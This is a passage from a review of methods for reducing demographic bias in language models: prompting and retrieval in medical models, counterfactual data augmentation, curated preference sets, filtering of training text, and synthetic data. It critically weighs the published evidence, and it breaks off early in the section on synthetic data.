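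Few studies have tested remedies in medicine. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that prompt engineering "showed promise" in some of them. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave 286 radiology cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each case had eight versions, which combined four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. The models had to name the diagnosis, so the test measured whether they were equally accurate across groups. The study compared different prompts, none of which mentioned bias. There were ten significant differences between groups with a basic prompt, four with a prompt to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none with a step-by-step prompt.

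Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased and that chain of thought may help, but chance could explain both findings. They made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 of these 288 comparisons would look significant even if no bias existed, and they found 14. The uneven split between prompts is more suggestive, but many comparisons share the same group of patients, so one unusually low score can produce several significant differences.

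There is even less evidence for retrieval. In *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025) gave models exam questions along with passages from medical abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia, and varied the patient's race and gender. In the main fairness test, which used DeepSeek-R1-8B, the documents retrieved for different versions of a question overlapped by only 68%, so changing the patient's group also changed the evidence the model read.

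Without a remedy, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher for the best-served group than for the worst-served. Three prompting methods reduced the gap to between 9 and 11 points. The most effective remedy was majority voting, which means asking the same question for patients from several groups and keeping the most common answer. It reduced the gap to 7 points.

These figures are weak evidence for any of the remedies. Average accuracy was 18.7% without a remedy and 22.9% with the vote, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The remaining gap is also puzzling, because a vote that gives every version of a question the same answer should leave no gap. Ji and colleagues compared prompts within a system that always retrieved documents, so their results can't show whether retrieval made the answers fairer. A hospital could test this by running the same patient cases with and without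 the relevant clinical guideline in the prompt, then comparing the accuracy of the recommendations and the gaps between groups.

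## What does rewriting or rebalancing the training text achieve?

Prompts and retrieved documents leave the model unchanged. A developer who can train a model can also change the text it learns from. They can rewrite sentences so that different groups appear equally often in the same contexts, or add a small set of carefully chosen answers. Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most apply these methods through fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of text.

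### Swapping the groups

The best-known way to rewrite training text is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. The developer lists pairs of words that mark gender, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman". Lu and colleagues used 124 pairs.
2. A program finds every sentence that contains a listed word.
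3. The program copies the sentence and replaces each listed word with its partner.
4. The model trains on the copies, either alone (one-sided CDA) or together with the originals (two-sided CDA).

Suppose a collection has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with "she" and 10 with "he". Two-sided counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) keeps these sentences and adds a copy of each with the pronoun swapped, so the copies have 90 with "he" and 10 with "she". The collection now has 200 sentences, 100 with each pronoun, and the word "nurse" no longer helps to predict which pronoun follows.

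*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version without duplicates, because text in which almost everything appears twice has unnatural word frequencies. For each document, the program swaps the gendered words with 50% probability and otherwise leaves the text unchanged.

| Training text | Sentences with "she" | Sentences with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 |
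| One-sided CDA | 10 | 90 |
| Two-sided CDA | 100 | 100 |
| Coin-toss substitution, on average | 50 | 50 |

One-sided CDA makes sense for a model that has already learned from the original text, because the reversed copies counteract what it learned. But Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, found that it changed their models more than two-sided CDA did and sometimes overcorrected, so that the models linked professions to the opposite gender.

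Most nurses are women, so text perfectly balanced between male and female nurses misrepresents the profession. The balance helps when a model has to work out whom "she" refers to, but not when someone asks it what share of nurses are men.

### Where swapping fails

Some sentences stop making sense when only the listed words change. If a man writes that his pregnant wife is exhausted, a simple swap produces a pregnant husband. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) swaps genders to create test cases rather than training text, and it avoids this problem by having a language model rewrite the whole story. In this example, the narrator becomes a woman and is now the pregnant spouse. If no coherent version exists, the model has to reject the swap.

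Names cause the most common errors. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) checked 500 swapped sentences and found 22 faulty ones (4.4%), mostly because a man's name was now paired with "she". Lu and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors by leaving a gendered word unchanged when it refers to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this can make the bias worse. If a text describes Tom and then says "he is a successful and powerful executive", two-sided CDA adds an identical copy, so "he" appears with "executive" twice as often in the training text.

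They solve this by swapping the names too. They paired 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names from American records, matching them by how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender. Without the first condition, the very common "James" might become the rare "Sybil". Without the second, "Taylor", which both men and women use, might become "John". A text about a man named Taylor would then call him "John" but refer to him as "she".

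Swapping genders can also create false statements about history. Webster and colleagues, for example, turned a Wikipedia sentence about the man who pioneered a church into one about a woman who did so. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a set of test sentences, counts a swap as invalid if it gives a historical person the opposite gender, but training collections are usually too large to check this way.

In languages with grammatical gender, changing the gender of a noun means changing other words too. The Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" says that a male German engineer is very skilled. For a woman, it becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", and four of the six words change. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that analyses a sentence's grammar, changes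 the gender of one noun, identifies the words that must agree with it, and changes their endings. It produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Augmenting the training text this way cut gender stereotyping in small language models by a factor of 2.5, averaged across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. The system still handled phrases such as "an engineer and a writer" poorly, because it could not tell whether both nouns described the same person.

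A fixed list also misses any word that isn't on it, as Tokpo and Calders (2023) note in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, so they trained a model to do the rewriting instead. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) provides 98,583 text examples for training such a model.

### Early results depended on the test

Webster and colleagues trained BERT Large, a Google model that predicts missing words, from scratch with two-sided CDA on Wikipedia. They measured gender associations in five ways, each with an ideal score of zero.

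| Test | Without CDA | With CDA |
|---|---|---|
| Linking "she" to professions with many women | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Rating "a nurse" as more similar to "a woman" than to "a man" | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Filling blanks differently after words such as "poetess" | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Filling blanks differently after names such as "Maria" | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Recognising professions unequally in real biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 |

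The model's accuracy hardly changed. CDA helped on the three tests that use gendered words like those on the swap list, but did little for names and nothing for biographies. In a further experiment, the researchers swapped only names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each replacement at random. The score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, and the score for the remaining names fell from 2.5 to 2.0. The effect therefore spread to names that were not swapped, but it was much smaller for them.

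Hall Maudslay and colleagues saw a similar pattern in word vectors trained on news text. Plain CDA halved the association of men with mathematics and women with art, from 1.32 to 0.67. The association of men with careers and women with family barely changed, from 1.74 to 1.79. The career and family test represents the genders by first names, which plain CDA doesn't swap.

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) by giving already trained models further training on Wikipedia sentences with the group words swapped. They used StereoSet, where the ideal score is 50, and SEAT, which measures how closely a model's internal vectors link a group to a concept and has an ideal score of 0. For gender, BERT improved slightly on StereoSet, from 60.28 to 59.61, but got worse on SEAT, from 0.620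 to 0.722. GPT-2 got worse on both. For race and religion, CDA improved both models' SEAT scores. *What Changed?* (2022) found that CDA lowered scores on CrowS-Pairs but had no clear effect on SEAT.

### Adding context to the swapped sentences

Fine-tuning on crudely swapped sentences can also make a model less fluent. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes Context-CDA, which is meant to prevent this by making the new sentences more natural. A program first swaps the gendered words in sentences from news commentary, and Llama 3 8B Instruct then rephrases each sentence with more context.

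The next step removes sentences likely to confuse the smaller model. For each sentence, the system generates several rephrasings and groups those that mean the same thing. If the rephrasings have many different meanings, the sentence is probably ambiguous or too complex. The system discards the 30% of sentences whose rephrasings vary most in meaning, and the smaller model trains on the rest.

The table shows the results for BERT and GPT-2. The fluency score is the percentage of StereoSet items on which the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful continuation than to a meaningless one.

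| Model | StereoSet bias (50 is ideal) | Fluency | CrowS-Pairs bias (50 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

A loss of fluency can also lower the bias score, because a model that chose at random would score 50 on both measures and so look perfectly fair. Plain CDA moved GPT-2's fluency score 29% of the way towards 50. If that damage had weakened all of the model's preferences equally, the bias score would have fallen from 63.2 to about 59.4 with no real gain in fairness. That fall is roughly two-thirds of the drop the researchers measured. Context-CDA moved fluency only 8% of the way towards 50 but cut the lean towards stereotypes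 by more than half, so damage to the model explains little of the improvement.

This is good evidence that better sentences make CDA less harmful, but Parihar, Parde and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the method sacrifices no fluency. BERT lost 1.2 points and GPT-2 lost 2.2. BERT also still preferred the stereotype in almost 58% of cases. When the researchers then trained the models for practical tasks, such as recognising professions in biographies, Context-CDA mostly reduced bias about as much as plain CDA. They also chose the 30% threshold by comparing scores on the benchmarks in the table, which may slightly inflate the method's results.

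The plain CDA results also conflict with the earlier survey. On StereoSet's gender questions, GPT-2's score fell from 63.17 to 57.34 here but rose from 62.65 to 64.02 in Meade and colleagues' experiment. The two groups used different text (news commentary and Wikipedia) and may have trained for different lengths of time. A developer therefore can't assume that CDA will move the score in a particular direction, even with the same model and benchmark.

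### Tests on larger models

Most CDA experiments use very small models. BERT Large has 334 million parameters, and the newest model in the Context-CDA experiments was Llama 3.2 1B, from 2024. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) still used only BERT and three similar models.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their system, which covers gender, religion and age, filters out stereotyped sentences, then balances the groups using a form of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) that takes grammar and context into account. The processed text contained fewer stereotypes and represented the groups more evenly, but models fine-tuned on it did not consistently score better on bias benchmarks.

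Görge and colleagues also criticise how researchers usually measure the effect. Fine-tuning on any text can change a bias score, so a fair comparison needs a second model fine-tuned on the original text. Suppose a model's score falls from 60 to 56 after training on rewritten news articles, but to 57 after training on the original articles. The rewriting then accounts for only one of the four points. Parihar, Parde and colleagues compared Context-CDA with plain CDA and with the unchanged models, but not with models trained on the original news commentary. Their figures are therefore better evidence that Context-CDA outperforms plain CDA than that either method reduces bias.

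### Small sets of chosen answers

A developer can write a few examples of how the model should respond instead of rebalancing a large collection. In an early test published in 2021, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison at OpenAI wrote down the positions they wanted a model to take on sensitive topics, such as opposing unhealthy standards of beauty. They then prepared a "values-targeted dataset" of 80 short questions with answers that reflected these positions. After GPT-3 was fine-tuned on this dataset, human raters judged its answers closer to the stated positions, and the effect increased with model size. The study also included a control model trained on a similar amount of neutral text, a comparison missing from many later studies of counterfactual data augmentation.

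Preference sets pair each good answer with a bad one, so that the model learns from the contrast. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) created *GenderAlign* because they found problems in HH-RLHF, a widely used public preference set. Of the 3,154 examples about gender bias in HH-RLHF, 293 (9%) had a biased answer marked as preferred.

GenderAlign contains about 8,000 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers collected sentences that expressed gender bias, along with passages from five books about gender differences. GPT-3.5 turned each sentence or passage into a question and wrote an unbiased answer, which became the preferred one. The rejected answer came from a version of Llama 2 7B without safety training. In one biased reply, the model agrees that it is normal for women to cook at home because this is a traditional role.

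Human reviewers found that 99.7% of the preferred answers were free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected answers were biased. So in about half the pairs, the preferred answer is just better written or more helpful. Training on these pairs makes the model write more like GPT-3.5, which may improve its answers without making them fairer.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 2 on the set with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Human evaluators then ranked answers from three versions of each model from least to most gender-biased, giving 3 points for first place and 1 for last.

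| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 1.91 | 2.01 |
| GenderAlign | 2.51 | 2.35 |

GenderAlign did better than the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF with fewer than a fifth as many examples, partly because it covers different kinds of bias more evenly. The HH-RLHF examples mostly concern discriminatory language, while GenderAlign also has many about stereotypes, unequal treatment at work and school, and prejudice against LGBTQ+ people. When the researchers trained models on 1,000 examples from either set, the models did better if the sample followed GenderAlign's mix of biases.

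The test questions came from GenderAlign itself, so they closely resembled the training questions. On BBQ, a more independent check, the ambiguous bias score fell from 2.2 to 0.3 for the 7B model and from 2.5 to 1.7 for the 13B model. But after training, the 7B model answered only 30.7% of the questions correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options, so its low bias score is weak evidence that training made it fairer. Both models are also several generations old.

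### Does fine-tuning remove a bias or cover it?

A fine-tuned model may have lost a stereotype, or it may have learned to avoid expressing it when a question is obviously about prejudice. The best way to tell which has happened is to test the model before and after training, using some questions that are obviously about prejudice and some that are not.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further on requests and good replies. They used WinoBias to measure how strongly a model links each of 40 occupations to one gender. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. The study used explicit questions, such as whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver", and implicit ones, in which the model had to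 match "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver".

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Size of occupational gender bias (0 is ideal) | 40.9 | 34.1 |
| Falcon 40B | Size of occupational gender bias (0 is ideal) | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Explicit racial bias (0% is ideal) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Implicit racial bias (50% is ideal) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

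General instruction tuning reduced gender bias only slightly in Mistral and Falcon. The pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the results before and after tuning. This doesn't show what training aimed specifically at gender bias would do.

Sun, Mao and colleagues interpret the Llama results as evidence that alignment hides prejudice and even makes it worse. They argue that the aligned model does not treat "black" and "white" as possible references to race, so its safety training never takes effect. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the implicit score was 38.5%, a lean in the opposite direction.

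However, the same finding weakens the claim that alignment increased racial bias. If the model interprets "black" as a colour, matching it with "revolver" may reflect the usual colour of guns more than an association with Black people. Tests that made the colour meaning explicit gave almost the same score, 93.6%. But colour may not explain everything. When the researchers edited the internal activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B so that it processed the two words as references to race, its implicit score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, still well above 50%.

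*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed Llama 3.2 1B and 3B through alignment training. Explicit bias fell steadily, almost to zero in the 3B model, while implicit bias stayed about the same. The rise in implicit bias in Llama 3 70B may therefore be unusual, but in both experiments alignment reduced only explicit bias.

Tests on newer models also show large differences between tasks. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, on about 45,000 prompts. In fill-in-the-blank questions about race, the models refused 13.6% of prompts with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. The models thus called a privileged group pure more readily than they called a disadvantaged one polluted, although both answers support the same hierarchy.

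Kumar and colleagues conclude that alignment redirects bias instead of removing it. Their data don't establish this, because they had no versions of the models from before alignment. Some results also conflict with their account. They expected more stereotyping on less obvious tests, but GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotyped option every time when asked directly which group should get a role or resource, compared with 57% of the time when completing sentences. The fill-in-the-blank questions are also flawed, since a model that answers "Brahmin" when asked which caste "was considered pure and sacred" may only be reporting what people have believed.

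A model has to know a stereotype to recognise and reject it, so its answers can become fair without the association disappearing. Users need the training to work even when a request doesn't look like a question about prejudice. The before-and-after evidence suggests that general fine-tuning often fails in these cases. Training had a similar weakness in the DPO experiment with stereotyped documents, where it lowered the 7B model's own bias but left the model just as responsive to the documents. Developers can check for this by testing the model on the tasks it will perform, before and after fine-tuning, and comparing it with a control model trained on the unaltered text.

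## What does filtering the training text remove?

Most developers of large models filter their training text to remove abuse, pornography and badly written pages. If they remove too much, they have to restore the text and train the model again, whereas they can put documents back into a retrieval corpus without retraining.

Filtering the training text can make a model less likely to write abuse without weakening its stereotypes. It can also remove much of what the model would have learned about a group. Abuse, stereotyping and knowledge of groups therefore need separate measurements. Most of the evidence comes from small or old models.

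### How filters choose what to drop

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words that disqualify any page containing them. The best-documented case is the English web collection C4, which dates from April 2019. Its makers used a public list of "bad" words that was first compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. The list contains slurs, but also ordinary words such as "sex". The table shows what the list would do to four imaginary pages.

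| Page | Listed word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic advises gay men on safer sex and HIV tests | "sex" | Dropped |
| A post insults gay men with a slur | the slur | Dropped |
| A post calls gay men a danger to children | none | Kept |
| A cake recipe | none | Kept |

The blocklist removes one abusive page and the only useful page about gay men. A model trained on the remaining text would learn about gay men only from a hostile post.

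A toxicity classifier is a model trained on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It gives each text a probability of being toxic, and the developer drops everything above a threshold, such as 0.8. A good classifier could keep the clinic's page and catch the hostile post that contains no slur, but it also learns the labellers' mistakes.

Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish reference texts, such as Wikipedia articles, from random web pages, then drop the pages that score lowest. The choice of reference texts therefore determines what counts as quality. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the classifier used to filter the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, learned to give higher scores to synthetic instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A classifier examined in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) gave higher scores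 to short texts because its reference texts happened to be short.

Such preferences can also favour some writers over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to text from wealthier, more urban and more educated places, although these factors explained little of the variation in scores.

### Pages lost from C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but these pages held about a fifth of the text. Long pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

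When 100,000 of the removed pages were sorted into 50 clusters by topic, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, health, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more closely associated with removal than words for racial or ethnic groups. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

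Dodge and colleagues also used a program that estimates a text's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the program makes many mistakes. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three speakers of African American English to check texts from C4 that the same program had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program had rated 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. However, a search with a different program, which looks for grammatical features such as the missing "is" in "he at home", showed that the blocklist had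 made every feature rarer. The blocklist therefore probably does remove the dialect disproportionately, even if the 42% figure is wrong.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters on a newer web collection, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. They again selected the texts with the dialect program, so some filters may have been rejecting lists of keywords rather than the dialect.

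### Seven filters compared

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each, all from August 2024 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They identified the people named in the samples who have Wikipedia pages and looked up their gender and origin. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

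| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
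| Quality, based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that blocklists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible in training data. Their figures show that most of these filters do lower women's share of mentions, but only slightly. The C4 blocklist, for example, lowers it from 21.5% to 21.2%. The Reddit-based quality filter raises it to 24.7% because it removes more mentions of men. Most of the imbalance therefore exists before filtering.

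A blocklist like C4's would cause larger losses in practice, because it drops a whole page for one word, while Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence that contained the word. Some of the removed text is what the filters were meant to remove. For example, the most common occupation among Western women in the removed sentences was pornographic actor.

The quality filters removed far more text than the others but were poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. The toxicity classifiers also often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

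It is hard to tell which groups' text is missing from the training data of current commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers of recent models tend to publish neither their filters nor the results. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, describes the filters only in general terms, as heuristics and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content.

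### When the flag rates mislead

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on another sample of Common Crawl. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check the requests and answers of a system in use. The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that each filter and guardrail flagged.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
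|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (classifier for abuse) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't measure the share of all text about a group that a filter removes. Suppose a sample has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 10 sentences about group A, 8 of them because of the blocklist, and 100 about group B, 50 of them because of the blocklist. The blocklist's rate is 80% for A and 50% for B, even though it removed more than six times as many sentences about B.

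The table shows that flagged sentences about transgender people are unusually likely to contain a word from the C4 blocklist, which is mostly sexual vocabulary. It doesn't establish the broader conclusion of Stranisci and colleagues that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, because Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people.

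The highest rates were for sentences about Central America. The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% of them and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. The rates may be so extreme because many of the sentences came from a few similar adult websites.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes how scraping off a little rough skin makes it possible to examine a wart. The percentage would probably differ in a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, the result suggests that the filters often remove harmless or useful text.

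### What happens to the model

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest early evidence that reducing toxicity can harm minority users. The researchers used four methods to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, less toxic. Only one, further training on comments labelled as harmless, resembles filtering the training text. The other three change or select the model's output during generation.

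Detoxification raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but raised it more on harmless tweets that were in African American English or mentioned a minority. One of the output methods raised it 2.1-fold on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on those that mentioned a minority. Human raters also found that the detoxified models continued text in African American English less well.

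Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used to train the classifiers. People unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many toxic comments because the abuse targets these groups. A classifier trained on these comments learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity. A developer who uses it to filter training text would repeat the error on a much larger scale.

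Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on C4 after different amounts of filtering. Models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text, which matters for a company that wants a model to moderate comments. Removing the most toxic 39% of the data also lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%, though some of the drop may come from having less text. Quality filtering improved performance but made the models' writing more toxic.

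### Effects on stereotypes

A blocklist would keep a stereotype that contains no slur or swear word, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Dodge and colleagues found that C4 still associated some ethnic groups with more positive language than others after all its filters. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the words with a positive or negative tone were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built from a model trained on C4 showed the same preference.

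Removing toxic text can still reduce stereotyping. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models similar to BERT on about 100 million words of text, in which 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. They measured bias as the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores. Removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly hurt performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the loss of text alone can't explain the improvement.

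Rewriting the toxic sentences with Llama 3.3 70B, instead of removing them, hardly reduced bias. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added its own biases. Another possible reason is that a rewritten sentence can lose its insults but keep its stereotype. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that rewriting substantially reduced toxicity but somewhat degraded the quality of the text and features such as sarcasm. Rewriting may therefore reduce toxicity much more than it reduces stereotypes.

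### Should toxic text stay in?

Some researchers argue that a model needs to see abuse in training to learn what to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment behind this view in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% across versions.

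They then tried to make the models less toxic, including by steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one whose training text was 10% 4chan. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that can draw out toxic text, so lower scores are better.

| Later correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
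|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan model was more toxic before correction but less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues explain that it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so steering can change that representation with less effect on the model's other abilities. Steering helped most when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan.

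Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the other model's, which explains part of the steering result. Medium steering of the 4chan model does about as much damage as strong steering of the other, so comparing those two is fairer. In that comparison, the 4chan model is still far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are stronger evidence, because the 4chan model did much better on both tests with almost no extra damage.

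One model with about a billion parameters is too little evidence for Li and colleagues to call this a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data. They also added extreme text to an already filtered collection, whereas a developer has to decide what to do with the milder mixture that a filter would remove.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of filtering depends on which behaviour the developer wants to prevent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats gave lasting protection against misuse, but filtering did not seem to protect against toxicity in the same way. A model can't explain a laboratory method it has never read about, but it needs no special knowledge to produce abuse, and it may be worse at recognising abuse if it has never seen any.

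*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual medical terms and phrases from the training text made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, while removing whole medical documents made it harder. Removing terms helped because the model could then tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, since most words in an insult also appear in harmless text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) favours keeping some bad examples but filtering out especially harmful ones.

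Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. For comparison, Li and colleagues tested a method that began each training text with a statement of whether it was toxic and later prompted the model to continue a text labeled non-toxic. This cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 30.1.

The case for keeping toxic text is separate from the case against blocklists. Li and colleagues want to include some abuse in the training data, while Dodge and colleagues want to keep the health advice and political debate that blocklists remove along with it. Adding 4chan posts to C4 would not restore a clinic's page that a blocklist had removed. A developer could restore such pages whatever the right amount of abuse turns out to be, and could check a filter before training by counting how much harmless text about each group it removes.

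## Does synthetic data reduce bias or pass it on?

Filtering can only remove text. If a collection has few biographies of male nurses, a developer can add more by having a language model write them. Researchers call such text synthetic data. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) argues in general terms that a developer can generate fair data from unfair data and train a fairer model on it. That argument assumes a generator with built-in fairness constraints. An ordinary language model has none, so a developer who asks for 500 biographies of male nurses controls how many there are but not how they portray the men.

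### From the prompt to the trained model

A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. The developer writes a prompt that fixes the topic and the group, such as "Write a short professional biography of a male nurse", often with a few human-written examples.
2. A model answers the prompt many times, with some randomness so that the texts differ.
3. A filter drops texts that are malformed, repetitive, toxic or openly stereotyped.
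4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the remaining texts, alone or mixed with real ones.

*ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (2024) tested this approach with text written by ChatGPT, using targeted prompts for one category of bias and general prompts for a broader range. The researchers also scored the generated sentences for toxicity and negative sentiment. The table shows how much measured bias fell after fine-tuning.

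| Model and prompts | Reduction on StereoSet | Reduction on CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, targeted | 10.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-2, general | 5.3% | 5.1% |
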